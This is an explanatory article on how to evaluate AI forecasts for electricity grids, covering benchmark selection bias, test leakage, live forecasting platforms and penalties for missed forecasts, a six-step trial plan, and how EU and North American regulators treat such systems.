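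### Choices made after seeing the results

*Energy-Arena* (Kleinebrahm, Berrisch and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 2,400 energy forecasting papers published in 2025. It argues that the accuracy gains they report are often not comparable, because each study picks its own markets, test period and inputs, and may tune rival models less carefully than its own.

An honest team can still overestimate its model's accuracy by picking the version with the best test score. Suppose it tries 20 equally good versions, and luck in the test period moves each one's measured error up or down by about 3%. If the luck is independent, the version with the lowest error will look about 5.6% better than it is, and that gain will disappear in live use. Versions of one model usually make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller. Choosing the test months, the baseline or the error measure after seeing the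 scores also makes a model look better than it is. Results on a popular public data set are inflated in the same way, because the whole field keeps the ideas that score well on it.

The usual way to keep a test independent is to reserve some data until the final stage, as NESO did when it tested an AI model for British wind farms. This works only once, because if the team changes the model after seeing the result, the reserved data have influenced the choice of model.

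Results from a fixed test period also become outdated. Kleinebrahm and colleagues point out that the method that performed best on data from 2011 to 2018 may not be competitive in today's market.

### Foundation models that have already seen the test

*TS-Arena* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of leakage that can help a foundation model on a test. Leakage is direct when the training data includes the test series itself, and indirect when it includes a related series from the same period. One of the paper's examples is a model trained on a region's weather records and then tested on that region's solar output for the same months. The model was not trained on the solar figures, but it may have learned which weeks were cloudy.

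Benchmark designers have tried several ways to keep test data out of training. Some ask developers not to train on a published test set, which limits the data available for training and relies on everyone complying. Others use obscure data, or data behind a login, but these can still end up in the next model's training set. A researcher can also test only on data newer than the model, as Pan and Ezzat did with 2025 electricity prices, but this requires developers to disclose when their training data end.

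The only complete protection is to collect the forecast before the outcome exists. Several platforms now do this, including TS-Arena, Energy-Arena and Predico for energy, and *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) for time series in general.

### How the live platforms work

TS-Arena covers 186 series of demand, generation and prices from Germany, Finland and the United States. In each round, it releases the last 1,000 values of every series. Participants have 15 minutes or an hour, depending on the series, to upload their forecasts, and the window closes before the next value appears. The platform archives every version of the data, so researchers can later see the values a model received even if the operator has revised them.

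It supplies no covariates, so it can't test how well a model uses a weather forecast, which is a weakness for grid use. Its rounds also ignore market deadlines. The rounds for German day-ahead prices open at 14:00 UTC, three or four hours after gate closure.

The first published results are a backtest of 2025 in which each model enters only from its release date. This keeps the outcomes out of the training data, but nobody registered the forecasts in advance. Chronos-2 came first with a rating of 1289 on a scale like that of chess, and TiRex second with 1270. On the usual chess formula, a 19-point lead means winning about 53% of rounds, and the uncertainty on each rating is several times larger than the lead. A method that repeats earlier values from the same point in the cycle scored 922, so it would lose to Chronos-2 in about nine rounds out of ten.

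TiRex had a lower average scaled error than Chronos-2, 0.682 against 0.732. But TiRex entered at the end of May and Chronos-2 in mid-October, so the averages cover different seasons and can't show which model is better.

In Energy-Arena, participants run their own models and submit forecasts before the market deadline, for example noon on the day before delivery. They may use anything available by then, including purchased weather forecasts. They may also describe their inputs, but the platform doesn't check these descriptions. It ranks participants over rolling windows of 1 to 365 days. A buyer choosing between forecasting companies needs this kind of result, because it measures the whole service. But a researcher can't tell from it whether the winner had a better model or better weather data. EnergyBench separates the two by running every model itself on the same frozen inputs.

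The Belgian grid operator Elia pays outside forecasters through a platform called Predico, which the German operator 50Hertz also uses. According to Predico's *Elia Program*, prizes total €7,000 a month for each wind or solar resource, and day-ahead forecasts are due at 10:00. Elia receives a combination of the submitted forecasts. Carstens and colleagues report that, for Belgian offshore wind and solar, the platform improved on the current operational forecasts by 6% to 8% in root mean squared error and by 7% to 14% in the score for prediction intervals.

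An older document, Predico's *Participation Rulebook*, calls for at least 30 days of past forecasts from newcomers, which help decide how to combine their forecasts with those of other participants. It warns against submitting unrealistic forecasts fitted to the known outcomes. Payment depends only on live results.

### What a missed forecast should cost

The platforms differ most in how they treat a forecast that never arrives.

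| Platform | Who runs the models | Allowed inputs | Consequence of a missing forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Arena | Participants; the platform runs reference models | Past values of the series | No comparison in that round, so no cost |
| Energy-Arena | Participants | Anything available before the deadline, unchecked | No stated penalty |
| Predico | Participants | Anything, including bought data | The 75th-percentile score of that day's other participants |
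| EnergyBench | The organisers | One frozen, published set | A late run gets no score |

Leaving out failed runs makes an unreliable model look better than it is, because failures tend to come on difficult days. Suppose a month has 25 ordinary days and five stormy ones. Model A delivers a forecast every day and has an average error of 20 MW on ordinary days and 80 MW on stormy ones, or 30 MW over the month. Model B has an average error of 22 MW on ordinary days and crashes in every storm because the weather file arrives late. If only the days with forecasts are counted, B's average error is 22 MW, so it looks better than A even though it did worse every day.

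For each missed day, Predico's rule gives B the score that three quarters of the other participants matched or beat that day. If that score is 90 MW in a storm, B's average becomes (25 × 22 + 5 × 90)/30, or about 33 MW, and A wins. According to Predico's *Evaluation*, forecasters who miss more than five days in a month cannot win the monthly prizes, though they can still win daily ones.

Under this rule, a forecaster who expects to finish in the worst quarter on a stormy day does better by submitting no forecast, up to five times a month. The penalty also depends on how well rivals did rather than on the buyer's loss, which depends on what the buyer uses in place of the missing forecast.

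A company testing a model for itself can avoid both problems by scoring its own fallback forecast on every day the model fails. In EnergyBench, Chronos-2's wind error is 0.18 with weather data and 0.56 without. If the weather-based version fails on 2% of days and the history-only version replaces it, the combined error is about 0.188. A rival model that has an error of 0.185 and never fails would then be the better choice. If the weather-based version fails on 10% of days, the combined error is 0.218, which is 21% higher than 0.18.

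### A trial in six steps

1. Store everything from the first day. Save each input file exactly as it arrives, before any program cleans it, with its arrival time, the model version and the forecast. A cleaned copy isn't enough, because the cleaning program may itself be at fault, as it was with EnergyBench's false zeros in Danish demand. Storage is cheap. Ten weather variables from three weather models at 153 places for 48 hours come to about 220,000 numbers, less than 2 megabytes a day.

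2. Run the new model beside the current one, with the same cut-off and the same deadline, and don't act on its forecasts. Before the start, write down the error measure, the end date and the improvement that would justify a switch.

3. Compare the two on the same days, and give an interval. Suppose the current forecast misses by 100 MW on average and the new one by 95. Each forecast's daily error varies with a standard deviation of 50 MW, but the difference between the two on the same day varies by only 30, because hard days are hard for both. A 95% interval for the average difference then excludes zero after about 139 days (1.96 × 30/√139 ≈ 5). If the company compared the new model's errors with the old one's from different days, it would need about 770. Neighbouring days resemble each other, so the true numbers are higher, and the interval should come from resampling whole weeks. A trial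 that starts in October would also end in February without a summer day in it.

4. Replay recorded faults. An outage that happens once a year has only about a one-in-three chance of falling within 139 days, so the trial will probably miss it. Feed the model the stored files from real bad days, such as a half-loaded weather run or a stale one, and record whether the checks noticed, whether the fallback started in time and how large the error was. A company with no archive of its own can start with the snapshots that EnergyBench publishes.

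5. Choose the fallback and name the person on shift who may invoke it without asking the developers. The half hour between cut-off and gate closure leaves no time for a meeting, or for a second run if the first takes 17 minutes and fails at the end. For forecasts issued every hour, Predico's *Intraday Evaluation*, a draft, contains a sensible order: use the forecaster's latest earlier forecast for the same period, and failing that the day-ahead one.

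6. Use the new forecast for one region or a small share of the trading volume, then extend it. Keep the old model running, so that there is something to compare with when an alarm sounds.

### Utilities and vendors on the risk of going too slowly

Utilities and their suppliers worry at least as much about trials that never end. *Why can't utilities innovate?* (Roberts, 2026), an interview with Quinn Nakayama of the Californian utility PG&E and Hanna Grene of Microsoft, reports the complaint that every utility wants to be the third to adopt a new grid technology, so useful software stays in pilot projects for years. Nakayama proposes paying somebody to go first. Setting the end date and the required improvement in advance, as in step 2, costs nothing and addresses part of this complaint.

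Joseph Santamaria, who heads Amazon Web Services' energy and utilities business, claims that early adopters of AI for grid planning are getting faster approvals, fewer outages and lower costs (Santamaria (2026), in *Utilities can use AI to solve grid backlogs*). His company sells the computing behind such tools, and planning new connections is a different job from forecasting tomorrow's demand. Still, if a new forecast really is 5% better, the company testing it forgoes that gain until the trial ends.

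In October 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported an expert's view that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This supports step 1, but the article's summary identifies the speaker only as "one expert" and gives no employer or figures, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The expert may also have a commercial interest, since companies sell software for this purpose. For a numerical forecaster, at least, the problem is easy to solve, because anyone with the stored inputs, the code and the model's weights can run the forecast again.

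### Is a grid forecast high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI meant as a safety component in running the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on its AI Act Service Desk, gives examples of systems that qualify and systems that don't.

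| System | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasts used to optimise the grid | No | Separate systems handle the core safety functions |
| An assistant that predicts consumption at transmission, regional or local level | No | No direct safety function |
| Forecasts of grid imbalances, supervised by a person | No | No direct link between the system and the potential harm |
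| Detection of anomalies in grid data, to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | Listed without a separate reason |

So on the Commission's reading, an ordinary demand forecast is not a safety component. Wind, solar and price forecasts aren't on the list, but the same reasoning should exclude them. The imbalance example is the strongest evidence for this, because the Commission excludes the system even though it accepts that a malfunction could mislead market players and affect grid stability. However, that system has a human supervisor, and a forecast that switched reserves on by itself would be harder to classify.

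Monitors may be closer to the line than the forecasts they check. A monitor that tracks forecast errors and triggers a refit is probably outside, but one that searches live grid data for faults while operators decide how to distribute load could be inside. However, the Commission also lists anomaly detection as outside when it only gives a human operator something to check.

None of this is settled law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also describes its examples as non-exhaustive and open to change. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the category "a narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

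If these rules did apply to a forecaster, Article 12 of the Act would require it to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 15 would require it to withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies as far as possible, for example through backup plans. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning in service to limit feedback loops, which would matter for a model that updates its weights every day. Under Article 26, the company using the system would have to monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Six months is short for this purpose, because by September a company could have deleted the logs of January's cold spell.

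These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), which includes critical infrastructure, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The original date was 2 August 2026.

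### North American oversight

NERC regulates grid operators rather than their software. Its mandatory standards require the bodies that balance supply and demand to prepare a next-day plan covering expected demand and reserves, whatever method produces the forecast. Regulators tend to examine the forecast itself after something has gone wrong. In the inquiry into Winter Storm Elliott, FERC and NERC could compare 64 forecasts of peak demand with the outcomes only because the forecasts had been saved.

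On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, along with their policies and procedures (Walton 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The commission's concerns include hallucinations, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", the last of which best describes a demand model fed false zeros.

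The order defines an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, according to the fuller text in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Demand forecasts therefore belong in the inventory, even though the European Commission leaves them out of its high-risk category. The regulators already know that New York utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity use. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to serve customers, spot equipment problems early, and help with inspections and mapping, and that it will keep evaluating new uses. The commission plans to judge the utilities' procedures against commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance.
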